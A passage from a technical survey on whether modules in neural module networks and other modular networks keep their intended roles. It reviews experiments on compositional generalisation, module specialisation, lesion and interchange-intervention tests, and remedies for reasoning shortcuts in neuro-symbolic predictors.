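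| Design | Tree probability at start | Error, k = 1 | Tree probability at end, k = 1 | Error, k = 18 | Tree probability at end, k = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 31.9% | 0.08 | 4.0% | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.02 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.9 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

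At k = 1, training never found the tree layout when its starting probability was 0.1. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that 0.1 would be a lucky start on a realistic task, where the number of possible layouts grows exponentially.

The second row contains an oddity. These networks made only 1.6% errors at k = 1, although training had left the tree probability near one half. When the researchers ran the two layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time on new questions and the chain about 60%. The combined answer is

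P(yes) = 0.56 · P(yes | tree) + 0.44 · P(yes | chain).

If the tree assigns all its probability to the correct answer, that answer gets at least 0.56 overall, even when the chain assigns all its probability to a wrong one. The bad layout therefore affects the system's confidence but hardly changes its accuracy. Training probably did little to favour one layout over the other, because both could answer the training questions.

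A system can thus pass a generalisation test even when almost half of its output comes from a layout that fails the test. The two layouts share the same modules, which work well in one and poorly in the other, so whether a module keeps its role can depend on the program it is in.

In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree and let training decide which words each module received. Each module got a weighted mix of the three words, with weights that started out random. These networks got 27.2% of new questions wrong at k = 1, 2.8% at k = 2 and 0.2% at k = 18. At k = 2, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect, and the tenth got 26% wrong.

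Here the researchers could compare generalisation with a rough measure of roles. Write α(m, w) for the weight that module m gives to word w. Their measure is

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over m in {1, 2} of α(m, w) / (1 − α(m, R)).

κ equals 1 if X and Y each have their own module, and 0 if both modules attend to the same object word. At k = 1, the networks that generalised well tended to have a high κ, which supports inferring the modules' roles from generalisation. At k = 2, many networks generalised well with κ around 0.6, so good generalisation no longer required a clean separation.

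In typical successful runs, the two object modules also gave a lot of weight to the relation word, though their roles do not require it. Dividing by 1 − α(m, R) removes this weight from κ. SQOOP cannot detect it either, because every object pair in the training set appears with all four relations, so no test question joins an object to a relation for the first time. A generalisation test can expose drift only if the drift causes errors on the new combinations it tests.

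MAC shows a similar pattern. In three of 15 runs at k = 1, its error rate was only about 0.5%, and in successful runs one unit focused strongly on X and another on Y. But when the researchers fixed the attention so that half the units read X and the other half read Y, the network did worse than in those successful runs, so giving each unit the right word was not enough to make it perform its role.

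### How finely to divide the work

A designer also has to decide how much each module should cover. One module could handle all colours, or red and green could each have their own. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) compares such choices for the image encoder that extracts features, the modules that the program calls, and the classifier that gives the answer. All the networks received correct programs.

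The main tests used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, giving 450 combinations. Every network was close to 100% correct on combinations from training and much worse on new ones. The most successful designs had a separate image encoder for each group of related sub-tasks, such as one for all colours and one for all digits. They beat networks that shared everything and networks with a separate encoder, module and classifier for every value. Some of the gaps between designs were about 15 percentage points. Dividing only the encoder helped more than dividing only the later stages.

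The encoder matters for faithfulness because it is not part of the program. If most of the 7s in training are red, a shared encoder can produce a feature for "red 7" before any named module runs, so the colour module and the digit module both start from information that mixes colour and digit. This is only a plausible explanation, because D'Amario and colleagues leave the mechanism open. They ruled out a shortage of examples in two of the tests, where ten times as many images of the same combinations brought no improvement.

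They also made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so that each object appeared in training images with just one other. On new questions, the accuracy of a tree network with one shared module fell from 99.8% to 84%, and that of a tree network with a module for each word fell from 99.96% to 88.5%. The tree's near-perfect result therefore depended on varied images. When A never appears without B, training does much less to make the module for "A" distinguish A from B.

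D'Amario and colleagues then tested Vector-NMN, a module network whose modules pass each other vectors, on CoGenT, the CLEVR variant with restricted colours. Giving it separate encoders for each group of sub-tasks raised its accuracy on scenes with the changed colours from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar scenes from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions that ask for a shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two objects have the same shape.

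Shape and colour are still linked in the training data when the encoders are separate, so the shape encoder can use colour as a clue. The 52% score suggests that it often did. These scores suggest that the problem is with shape, but they do not identify the faulty module, whereas the masks of Mascharka and colleagues identified `attention[cube]`.

### Pressure towards reusable programs

If `filter` means different things in different programs, its module cannot learn a single role. In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) therefore tried to make learned programs more regular. They borrowed an idea from research on language evolution. When each generation learns a language from a limited sample, regular patterns survive because they are easy to learn, and arbitrary exceptions tend to disappear.

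Vani and colleagues treat the programs as a language that passes from a program generator to the modules. Training goes through a repeating cycle:

1. The generator and the modules learn together from answers, plus a small number of correct programs.
2. The generator writes programs for a large set of questions.
3. A new generator learns from those programs, but stops early, before it can memorise their quirks.
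4. New modules train on the new generator's programs, and the cycle starts again.

The test of iterated learning used SHAPES-SyGeT, a dataset of questions such as "Is a red shape above a circle?" about small grids of coloured shapes. Seven question templates appear in training and five only in the test. All the networks reached perfect accuracy on the training data. With 20 correct programs, iterated learning raised accuracy on the new templates from 60.5% to 85.8% for the best module design. With 135 programs, one for each distinct training question, it raised accuracy from 69.2% to 97.1%. An older module design gained only two or three points.

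The 85.8% is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. It also depended on using new modules in each generation. When Vani and colleagues kept the old ones, accuracy on new templates was 58.6%, no better than without iterated learning. Modules that have adapted to irregular programs may stay adapted to them, but the researchers offer another possible explanation, that half-trained modules on this small dataset easily memorise images while the programs are still poor.

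On CLEVR, training new modules for every generation would have taken too long, so the researchers kept the modules and replaced only the generator. They then tested the networks on CLOSURE, a set of questions that combine familiar CLEVR phrases in seven new ways. With 100 correct programs, iterated learning raised Vector-NMN's accuracy on six of the seven types. Accuracy on comparisons that use phrases such as "the same size as" rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, while accuracy on questions that join such a phrase to a spatial one with "and" fell from 40.0% to 33.5%. Most of the differences across the seven types are smaller than or similar to the spread between runs. In a preliminary test on GQA, which uses real photographs, accuracy also rose from 45.5% to 48.0% with 4,000 correct programs, close to the 48.6% that an ordinary network reached with 943,000.

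The researchers checked programs as well as answers, and iterated learning made many more of the programs correct. But they did not score module outputs, so it remains a reasonable assumption that regular programs lead to specialised modules.

### When the least faithful model generalised best

Subramanian and colleagues had both kinds of evidence for the same systems, faithfulness scores and generalisation tests, and the two did not always agree. On NLVR2 they tried three ways of making the test programs differ from the training programs:

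- Training programs had at most seven modules, and test programs had more.
- Training programs had at most one `filter`, and test programs had at least two.
- Training programs never contained both `filter` and `with-relation`, and test programs always did.

The paper compared Layer-count, Sum-count, and Graph-count combined with decontextualised words and pretraining. The more faithful models did not generalise better. Layer-count, which had by far the lowest faithfulness score, tended to do best. The paper gives no figures for these tests, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

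On DROP they found the opposite. They trained the text system on questions that require a maximum or "greater than" and tested it on questions that require a minimum or "less than", supplying correct programs throughout. Supervising module outputs, which also improves faithfulness, raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3.

One likely reason for the clash is that the two systems can bypass their modules in different ways. In Layer-count, `count` can rely on LXMERT's features instead of sensible outputs from `find`. A program with two `filter` steps arranges the modules in a new way, but LXMERT processes the input as it would any other sentence. A network that relies mostly on LXMERT may therefore generalise as LXMERT does, even if its modules do little.

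The DROP split makes drift easier to detect. A `find[touchdown]` that returns only the longest touchdown is good enough for the training questions. In a question about the shortest touchdown, the word "shortest" is new to `find`, and the module that picks the minimum is a fixed calculation on its input, so it cannot choose the shortest touchdown if that number is missing. Module supervision trains the system to collect all the numbers first, which the new questions require.

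Faithful modules can also be at a disadvantage if they are not very accurate. Suppose `find` and each `filter` give a correct box a score of 0.8. After one `filter` its probability is 0.8² = 0.64, after two it is 0.51, and after three 0.41. Sum-count adds up these shrinking probabilities, so it will undercount in long programs. Layer-count can partly avoid this because it does not depend on meaningful probabilities. Even the most faithful version was far from perfect, so such errors were probably common.

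Layer-count was also 2.5 to 2.8 points more accurate than the other two on ordinary test questions. If "generalise best" means the highest accuracy on the new programs, that lead alone could account for a small difference. The DROP gain of 46 points is much harder to explain away, though it comes from a single comparison, and the extra labels may have made the modules more skilled as well as more faithful to their roles.

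Generalisation is a useful sign of faithfulness when the answer has to pass through the modules and the likely shortcuts fail on the new questions. The DROP test meets both conditions. The NLVR2 tests don't meet the first, at least for Layer-count, and may not meet the second.

### New programs that compute old functions

A new program does not always require new abilities. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied this with small language models that apply a sequence of operations to a string, such as sorting its letters or keeping only the vowels. Some models were trained only on the final string, much like end-task supervision, and others on the result of every step. The models were tested on sequences of operations absent from training.

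Different sequences of steps often have the same overall effect. For example, finding the most common letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting and then finding the most common letter. Models trained only on final outputs were right 70% of the time when every test sequence had the same effect as some training sequence, but only 4% of the time when none did. In a separate test with random letter-substitution tables, where no two sequences have the same effect, these models scored exactly zero, while models trained on every step were almost perfect.

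Pruthi and colleagues used a strict check, counting two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same result on at least 1% of inputs. When they required 95% agreement instead, accuracy on the supposedly new sequences was 84%, because the looser check missed many partial matches.

These models had no separate modules, but the same problem can affect tests of module networks. For example, a shorter program could do the same work as the NLVR2 program about the brown dog's tongue. Nobody has counted how many of the long test programs are like this. If many are, Layer-count could have handled them without combining anything in a new way.

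SQOOP also has equivalent questions, because "Is A left of B?" and "Is B right of A?" always have the same answer. At k = 18, about 18 in 35 test questions restate a training question in this way, compared with only about 1 in 35 at k = 1. The k = 1 split, which is the hardest, is therefore much better evidence than the easier ones.

Failures also need careful interpretation. Even models trained on every step did worse when operations appeared in positions, or next to other operations, that were rare in training. A model that can sort only in contexts like those it was trained on has learned something narrower than its role, but it has not taken over another operation's work. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of language models, makes the related argument that identifying the right modules does not guarantee generalisation, because a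 new prompt can combine modules that have never had to fit each other.

Variety in the training data can also produce good generalisation without any modules, so two systems are only comparable on a generalisation test if their training data were equally varied. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that standard vision models handle new combinations better when they have trained on more kinds of combination, but that more examples of the same kinds are not enough. Making the model larger may not help. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no significant improvement on new combinations of visual transformations as models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, although these are all tiny by current standards.

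### Wrong names, right answers

In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) describe a system that generalised although it misread its inputs. They trained networks to solve number puzzles from images with clues from 0 to 4, then tested them on puzzles with clues from 5 to 9. The networks classified almost none of the new digits correctly. Yet a network that works through the puzzle in repeated steps solved 31 of 50 puzzles, while one that answers in one step solved 4.

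Shahid and Rothe attribute this to the rules, which only require the digits in a row, column or block to differ. The network placed images of different digits far apart in its internal representation, so it could distinguish a 7 from an 8 without identifying either. This resembles the reasoning shortcuts that swap two concepts.

Reading the symbols correctly did not ensure generalisation either. Both networks read about 95% of the training digits correctly, but across all the tests of new combinations the stepwise network scored 51.2% and the one-step network 11.3%. Shahid and Rothe call the one-step network "grounding-only", meaning that it learns only to connect images to symbols, but it also trains on complete puzzle solutions and lacks the other network's repeated steps. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of working in steps than about what correct symbols can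 achieve alone.

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still describes the benefit of modular structure for unfamiliar combinations as a hypothesis, with encouraging results in structured settings. For example, in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) built networks with separate channels for the independent parts of a task. These networks gave good answers well outside the range of their training data, and generalised better than fully connected networks. The channels' outputs also matched the true component functions, apart from a change of scale and an added constant.

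In this case the channels both generalise and keep their roles, but no channel receives another's inputs, which removes the main opportunity for drift. The unknown scale and constant could still mislead anyone who takes the outputs at face value.

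## Experiments on tasks whose true parts are known

Researchers write the rules that generate the data for a synthetic task, so they know exactly how the modules should divide the work, which nobody can say for every question about a photograph. They can then measure how close training comes to the right division. They can also disable a module or replace its output, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

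### Learning which module should do what

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small models on data of this kind. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which of R rules applies. The correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

so every rule is a different weighted sum of the same two numbers. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32. Other versions used sequences, in which the rule can change from one item to the next.

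The modular models had one module for each rule. Every module produces an output yₘ, and the model adds these up using weights pₘ that sum to 1. Ideally, each module would get all the weight for one rule and none for the others. The researchers compared four designs:

- The monolithic model is a single network without modules.
- In the modular model, each module sees the numbers and the rule label, and reports a confidence that determines its weight.
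- In the third design, the weights depend only on the rule label, so the numbers can't affect the choice of module.
- In the last, the researchers set the weights themselves, sending each rule to its own module. This is true routing.

With enough capacity, the first three designs can compute anything that the model with true routing can, so when they do worse, training has failed to find a solution they could compute.

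True routing gave the best results most often, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. The ordinary modular model usually beat the monolithic one, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic model was sometimes better. (The researchers used generic training settings throughout, so careful tuning might narrow these gaps.)

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

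To see what the modules were doing, Mittal and colleagues recorded how much weight each module received under each rule. Suppose four rules are equally common and a trained model has these weights:

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Module 3 is idle and module 4 does two jobs, a failure known as collapse. One of the paper's two collapse scores depends on the least used module:

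collapse = 1 − R · min p(m),

where p(m) is module m's share of the total weight. The shares here are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2, so the score is 1, the worst possible.

Specialisation needs a separate score. The paper has three, including

1 − I(m; r) / log R,

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between module and rule, meaning how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. Identifying one of four rules takes 2 bits. Modules 1 and 2 each identify a rule completely, while module 4 leaves two possibilities, so on average the module reveals 1.5 bits. The score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, and 0 would be perfect.

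A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If every module had a weight of 0.25 under every rule, none would be idle and the collapse score would be 0, but the specialisation score would be 1 because every module would contribute equally to every rule.

Both designs that had to learn their weights suffered from collapse, and both collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules increased. Basing the weights on the rule label alone helped only slightly, so the numbers in the input were not the only cause of these problems.

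### What a program settles

An explicit program supplies the routing, so no module can run in another's place. Mittal and colleagues' results suggest that this is an advantage, especially for systems with many modules. They are also consistent with the SQOOP experiments, in which training often failed to find a good layout by itself.

But the program only determines *when* each module runs. With true routing in the experiments above, a single module handles each example, so if it applies the wrong rule, the answer is usually wrong and training corrects it. In an NMN, several modules in a row contribute to one answer, so one can do another's work. The Layer-count system of Subramanian and colleagues called `find` whenever it should, yet its modules were very unfaithful. It would do perfectly on a collapse score, which measures how much each module is used but not what it computes.

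*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem mathematically. In its datasets, each object has features shared with other objects, such as colour, and a code unique to it. A network can use the shared features to predict outputs that depend on them, which also works for new objects, or it can partly memorise the answer for each code.

For linear networks, they proved that a single network trained by gradient descent mixes the two on every dataset in the family. Splitting the network by output helps, but a module that still receives the individual codes will use them. The two stay separate only when both the inputs and the outputs are completely split.

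They give the example of a module for "red" trained on many pictures containing a Ferrari logo. The module may learn to detect the logo or typical car features, and then do badly at finding a red ball. Correct routing doesn't prevent this, because every question about red things already goes to the right module. The training pictures have to separate redness from Ferraris.

### How much separation is enough

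*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested how much the connection between two modules must restrict the information they share before they specialise. Each module has 100 neurons and receives one handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and the other even. A module can do its part by recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit that indicates whether that digit is odd.

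The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network was allowed to use. A standard measure of structural separation is then

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p),

which is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and approaches 0.5 as the modules become disconnected. At p = 0.18, Q is already 0.35, or 70% of its maximum, but the modules showed little or no specialisation. On two of three measures, specialisation began to rise only when p was below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The remaining measure rose more gradually, mostly below p = 0.11.

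The published follow-up, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used smaller modules and revised the measures:

- Probing trains a separate network to read each digit from one module's activity.
- Ablation blanks out a module and records how much worse a shared readout becomes at naming each digit.
- Correlation checks whether a module's activity stays similar when one digit stays the same and the other changes.

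Suppose a probe can read a module's own digit every time and the other digit 55% of the time. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so the researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. The two accuracies become 1 and 0.5, and the difference between them is a specialisation of 0.5. A module that encodes its own digit and only whether the other is odd would score about 0.89, because a probe could still guess the other digit 20% of the time.

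All three measures again rose sharply only near the maximum separation. Their agreement is reassuring because probing alone would show that a module contains information, but not that the network uses it.

In the 2025 experiments, specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then reveals a lot about the other. It was much weaker when both modules saw both digits, and they then specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. A narrow layer of five neurons after each module helped the modules specialise.

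The shared-input result is the most worrying for NMNs, because contextualised representations give every module access to the whole sentence and a large module has plenty of capacity to use it. The exact thresholds are less informative, because a mask in a TbD-net, for example, has to carry far more than one bit to do its job.

Forcing modules apart during training can leave one of them contributing little to the task. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes a recurrent network trained with a penalty on information shared between two groups of neurons. In 10 of 20 runs, the network did not develop a clearly modular structure. In the failed run that the paper examines, one group handled nearly all of the task and the other produced mostly noise. This kept the penalty low because noise shares little information with anything.

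### Disabling a module, or turning it against its task

Ablation, or lesion testing, means removing part of a system to see what it can no longer do. It can reveal divisions of labour that nobody intended. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks without built-in modules to perform two additions, a + b and c + d. They then froze each network and searched for the weights it needed for one of the sums.

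Deleting the weights that a recurrent network needed for the first of two sums cut its accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. A simpler feedforward network showed the same pattern less clearly, with 20% accuracy on the first sum and 94% on the second.

A program prevents the obvious form of this duplication because every call to `find` uses the same parameters. But context can still make `find` behave differently from one sentence to the next.

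Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, went further by reversing modules as well as disabling them. They trained small networks to move an agent around a grid, with a penalty that favoured fewer and shorter connections. An algorithm then divided each trained network into modules. In several networks, the modules seemed to control movement along different axes.

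The researchers disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with a large negative number. In one network, this reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a three-dimensional task, disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. One would expect these effects if each module controlled one axis.

They also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. If the module chooses a direction, this should make the agent move the wrong way, which is worse than not moving along that axis. In the three-dimensional task, the average reward fell by 73% when a module was reversed, compared with 36% when it was disabled. In the network with the 95% reduction, up and down moves had succeeded 37 times for every failure. Disabling the module lowered this to 9 successes per failure, and reversing it led to 103 failures per success.

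The modules were less cleanly separated in networks with a weaker penalty. In one such network, disabling one module reduced moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced moves along the other axis by only 42%. The penalty also lowered the reward. At the point where modules emerged, the reduction was 11% to 13% in two tasks and 0.8% in the third.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained one network on five arithmetic rules, such as a + b and ab. Then, in the reverse of a lesion test, they kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule. With a strong enough penalty on the use of connections, the remaining part performed its own rule almost as well as the full network and did worse on the others. Without the penalty, extraction preserved the rule less well. They could also reconnect extracted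 parts, without retraining, to compute a(a + b), a rule the full network had learned. This is close to what a program of modules is supposed to do, though the early layers were still used for several rules.

### Swapping one result for another

An interchange intervention tests whether a module does its assigned job by replacing its output with a different valid output and checking for the specific change that the program calls for. This is a better test than a lesion, which shows that the module matters but not that it does its assigned job.

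Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, explain the test with a tiny network that computes "A and B". It has two internal units, one meant to represent A and the other B. With true as 1 and false as 0, the units compute

h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B and h₂ = 0.05A + 0.50B,

and the network answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05. For every other input it is at most 0.55, so the network always gives the right answer.

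Suppose we now run the network on "A false, B true", which gives h₂ = 0.50, but replace h₁ with 0.45, its value from a run on "A true, B false". If h₁ represents A and h₂ represents B, the network should behave as if both were true. But h₁ + h₂ is 0.95, so it answers False.

The swap shows that each unit also uses a little of the other's input. When both inputs are true, these two contributions of 0.05 each raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05. This is a small-scale version of a `find[dogs]` module that also uses the word "black". The network answers every ordinary input correctly but gets 26 of the 32 possible swaps right, or 81.25%.

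Geiger and colleagues turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. It repeatedly makes such swaps in the network and trains it to reduce the error, which is the difference between its answer and the intended program's answer after the same swap. After one training step, the small network gave the right answer for all 32 swaps. If the error reaches zero for every possible swap, the network is guaranteed to match the program's causal structure at the places tested.

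#### Learning to follow a pointer

They also tried the method on a grid of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Each of those three positions lacks certain digits during training. For example, the top-right position never shows a 1, 2 or 3. The test includes the missing cases.

| Training | Right answers on the test | Right answers after swaps |
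|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| With labels for each digit | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| With rearranged images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| With swaps, each position kept separate | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| With swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| With those swaps and labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The labels row need not contradict the evidence that supervising module outputs helps. The labels here train a side branch that reads the digit from the network's activity, and nothing forces the rest of the network to use the same information. In an NMN with a narrow interface, by contrast, the next module receives the supervised output.

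Much of the improvement probably comes from showing the network cases that were missing from its training. A swap between positions can move the internal state for a 3 from the bottom left to the top right, where no 3 appeared in training. Swaps that keep the positions separate never create such cases, and they failed. Rearranging the images provides similar cases without changing the network's internals, and it worked almost as well.

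A language task separates the two benefits more clearly. The network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network trained on recombined sentences answered perfectly but had very low accuracy after swaps. A network trained with interchange intervention training was nearly perfect on both. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well on new combinations while only one of them works in the intended way.

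The method did less well in a navigation task. Combined with labels, it raised accuracy on commands with new size combinations from 42% to 75%, but accuracy reached only 15% on routes in a new direction and 26% on routes of a new length.

#### Swaps in the dogs program

Geiger and colleagues used ordinary networks, but one could apply the same test to an NMN. For example, the programs for "There are two black dogs" and "There are two sleeping dogs" both begin with `find[dogs]`, so exchanging the two `find` outputs for the same picture should change neither answer. If `find` has been doing the filtering meant for `filter`, the first program may receive only the sleeping dogs and give a wrong count. This test would not require people to draw bounding boxes.

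An interchange intervention tests whether later modules use an output as the program specifies, but modules can pass with any encoding they share. The test would miss an inverted `find` whose `count` has adapted to it, because every swap would still produce the right result. Checking outputs against annotations can expose the inversion, so the two tests work best together.

### Moving beyond toy tasks

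Specialisation is much harder to judge without known rules. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object. They divided a layer of the classifier into four groups of neurons and allowed only the most active group to respond to each image. An extra training term rewarded even use of the groups, which prevented collapse onto a few of them.

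The mutual information between an image's class and the active group rose from 0.036 to 0.649, out of a possible 1.39, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Clustering the weights into groups without controlling which group responded raised the mutual information only to 0.049, so structural separation alone had little effect, as in the two-digit networks.

Their lesion test is less clear. Switching off a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the rest, a gap of 11.0, but an ordinary network divided into four blocks had a gap of 10.6 in the same layer. The difference was large only in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 for the groups and 6.8 for the ordinary network's blocks. The groups had become far better at sorting images by class, but in the earlier layer they were barely more specialised by the lesion test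 than the ordinary blocks. There is also no correct way to divide 100 classes among four groups, so neither number measures how far the groups were from an ideal division.

Experiments on small networks may also be misleading about the effect of size. In the two-digit experiments, scarce neurons and connections encouraged specialisation, which suggests that large models would be less likely to specialise. But those networks started from random weights. Pretraining may push large models towards the intended roles, and toy tasks can't show which effect is stronger.

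Interchange interventions have a different problem, which is that someone has to decide which part of the network should represent each step. On the pointer task, Geiger and colleagues found the method ineffective when they chose layers close to the output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to glucose prediction for people with type 1 diabetes and notes that the results can depend on this choice. In an NMN, the program fixes the choice in advance by giving each named step its own module and output.

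## Trials of remedies for wrongly learned concepts

The theory of reasoning shortcuts suggests several ways to prevent them, and researchers have tried many of these on benchmarks. Nearly all the trials use neuro-symbolic predictors with fixed rules, which are an easier case than a neural module network (NMN).

### Why one score is not enough

Many of the trials use rsbench, a collection of tasks from Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Its tasks provably allow shortcuts. Three of them come up repeatedly:

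- In MNIST-EvenOdd, the system adds two handwritten digits after training on only a few of the possible pairs.
- In Kand-Logic, it looks at several pictures of three coloured shapes and decides whether they all follow the same pattern, such as "all the same colour".
- In BDD-OIA, it looks at a dashcam image and decides which of four driving actions are safe. The rules use 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a red light.

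DeepProbLog, a predictor that applies logical rules to a network's probabilities, had an F1 score of 0.94 for answers on MNIST-EvenOdd but only 0.06 for concepts, with both scores averaged over the possible values. A reader who saw only the answer score would think the system had learned to read digits.

The concept score can also be misleading. On Kand-Logic, Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck model, which replaces the fixed rules with a learned linear layer and needs a few concept labels. It had the best concept score of the five models tested, 0.59, and the worst answer score, 0.36, because the linear layer was too simple for the task.

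Another measure, collapse, is the share of concept values that the model never outputs. A digit reader that outputs only four of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.6, which is about what DeepProbLog had on MNIST-EvenOdd. A digit reader that swaps 4 and 5 has a collapse of zero, so a low value does not rule out a shortcut.

The benchmark also shows that reusing wrong concepts can lower performance. In a computer-rendered version of the driving task, DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 under emergency rules that let an ambulance cross red lights.

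### What each remedy changes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, using DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks as predictors. Semantic Loss penalises a network for concepts that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks treat each statement as true to some degree between 0 and 1. The table gives concept F1.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
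|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Training with **concept labels** penalises the network directly for reporting the wrong concept. Enough labels can exclude every shortcut. However, Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that a network that sees the whole input could report a concept correctly in the labelled combinations and wrongly in others. In the worst case, every combination needs labels, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have up to about two million combinations. In the table, labelling every 4 and 9 did little by itself.

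**An entropy term** rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often across a batch. It needs few resources and discourages collapse, but it does not indicate which name belongs to which digit. Labels supply some of the names, which may be why the two work well together for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that only all three remedies together match prototypes for these two predictors, but in their table entropy and labels alone do so. For Semantic Loss, no combination without prototypes exceeded 0.46.

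**Reconstruction** adds a second network trained to redraw the input from the concepts. This provably reduces the number of shortcuts by preventing the system from merging different concepts, but the system can still swap their names. In street scenes, redrawing a pedestrian also requires separating the person from the background, which usually takes extra annotations.

**Smoothing** stops the network from being too confident in any concept vector. This blocks shortcuts that put all the probability on one wrong vector, but the network can still split it evenly between two vectors that both satisfy the rules. **Contrastive learning** trains the network to give the same concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. It resists merging concepts, as reconstruction does, but without a guarantee. The alterations must also preserve the image's meaning. Turning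 a 6 upside down, for example, would not work because it becomes a 9. The overview lists both methods as untested on its benchmark tasks.

**Processing objects separately** prevents a network from attributing one object's properties to another. It provably reduces the number of shortcuts, though some can remain, and the system needs fewer training examples because the same network reads every object. In photographs, a detector must first separate the objects, and its mistakes enter the training data.

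**Extra tasks or rules** can exclude all shortcuts if only the intended meanings satisfy every task and rule at once. In the driving task, a designer could add the rule that red and green lights never appear together. A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. This works only if the training images include such scenes. Some rules, such as those of addition, cannot be changed, and every extra task needs its own answers.

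The overview reports that many of these remedies' benefits do not carry over when the later steps are learned as well, and that concept labels can produce accurate concepts without producing the right rules. For an NMN, labels for `find`, such as those from GQA, therefore don't guarantee that `count` will use the output of `find` properly.

### Adding one sum at a time

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) measured the effect of adding examples to the four sums of MNIST-Half (0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6). It compared its own method with several others, and the table gives the percentage of digits that four of the systems read correctly.

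| Sums added to the original four | NeurASP | Matrix method | Semantic Loss | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0+2=2 | 97.4 | 68.3 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0+2=2, 0+3=3 | 91.7 | 80.1 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| 0+2=2, 0+4=4 | 99.4 | 81.8 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| all three | 99.3 | 99.5 | 27.1 | 0.2 |

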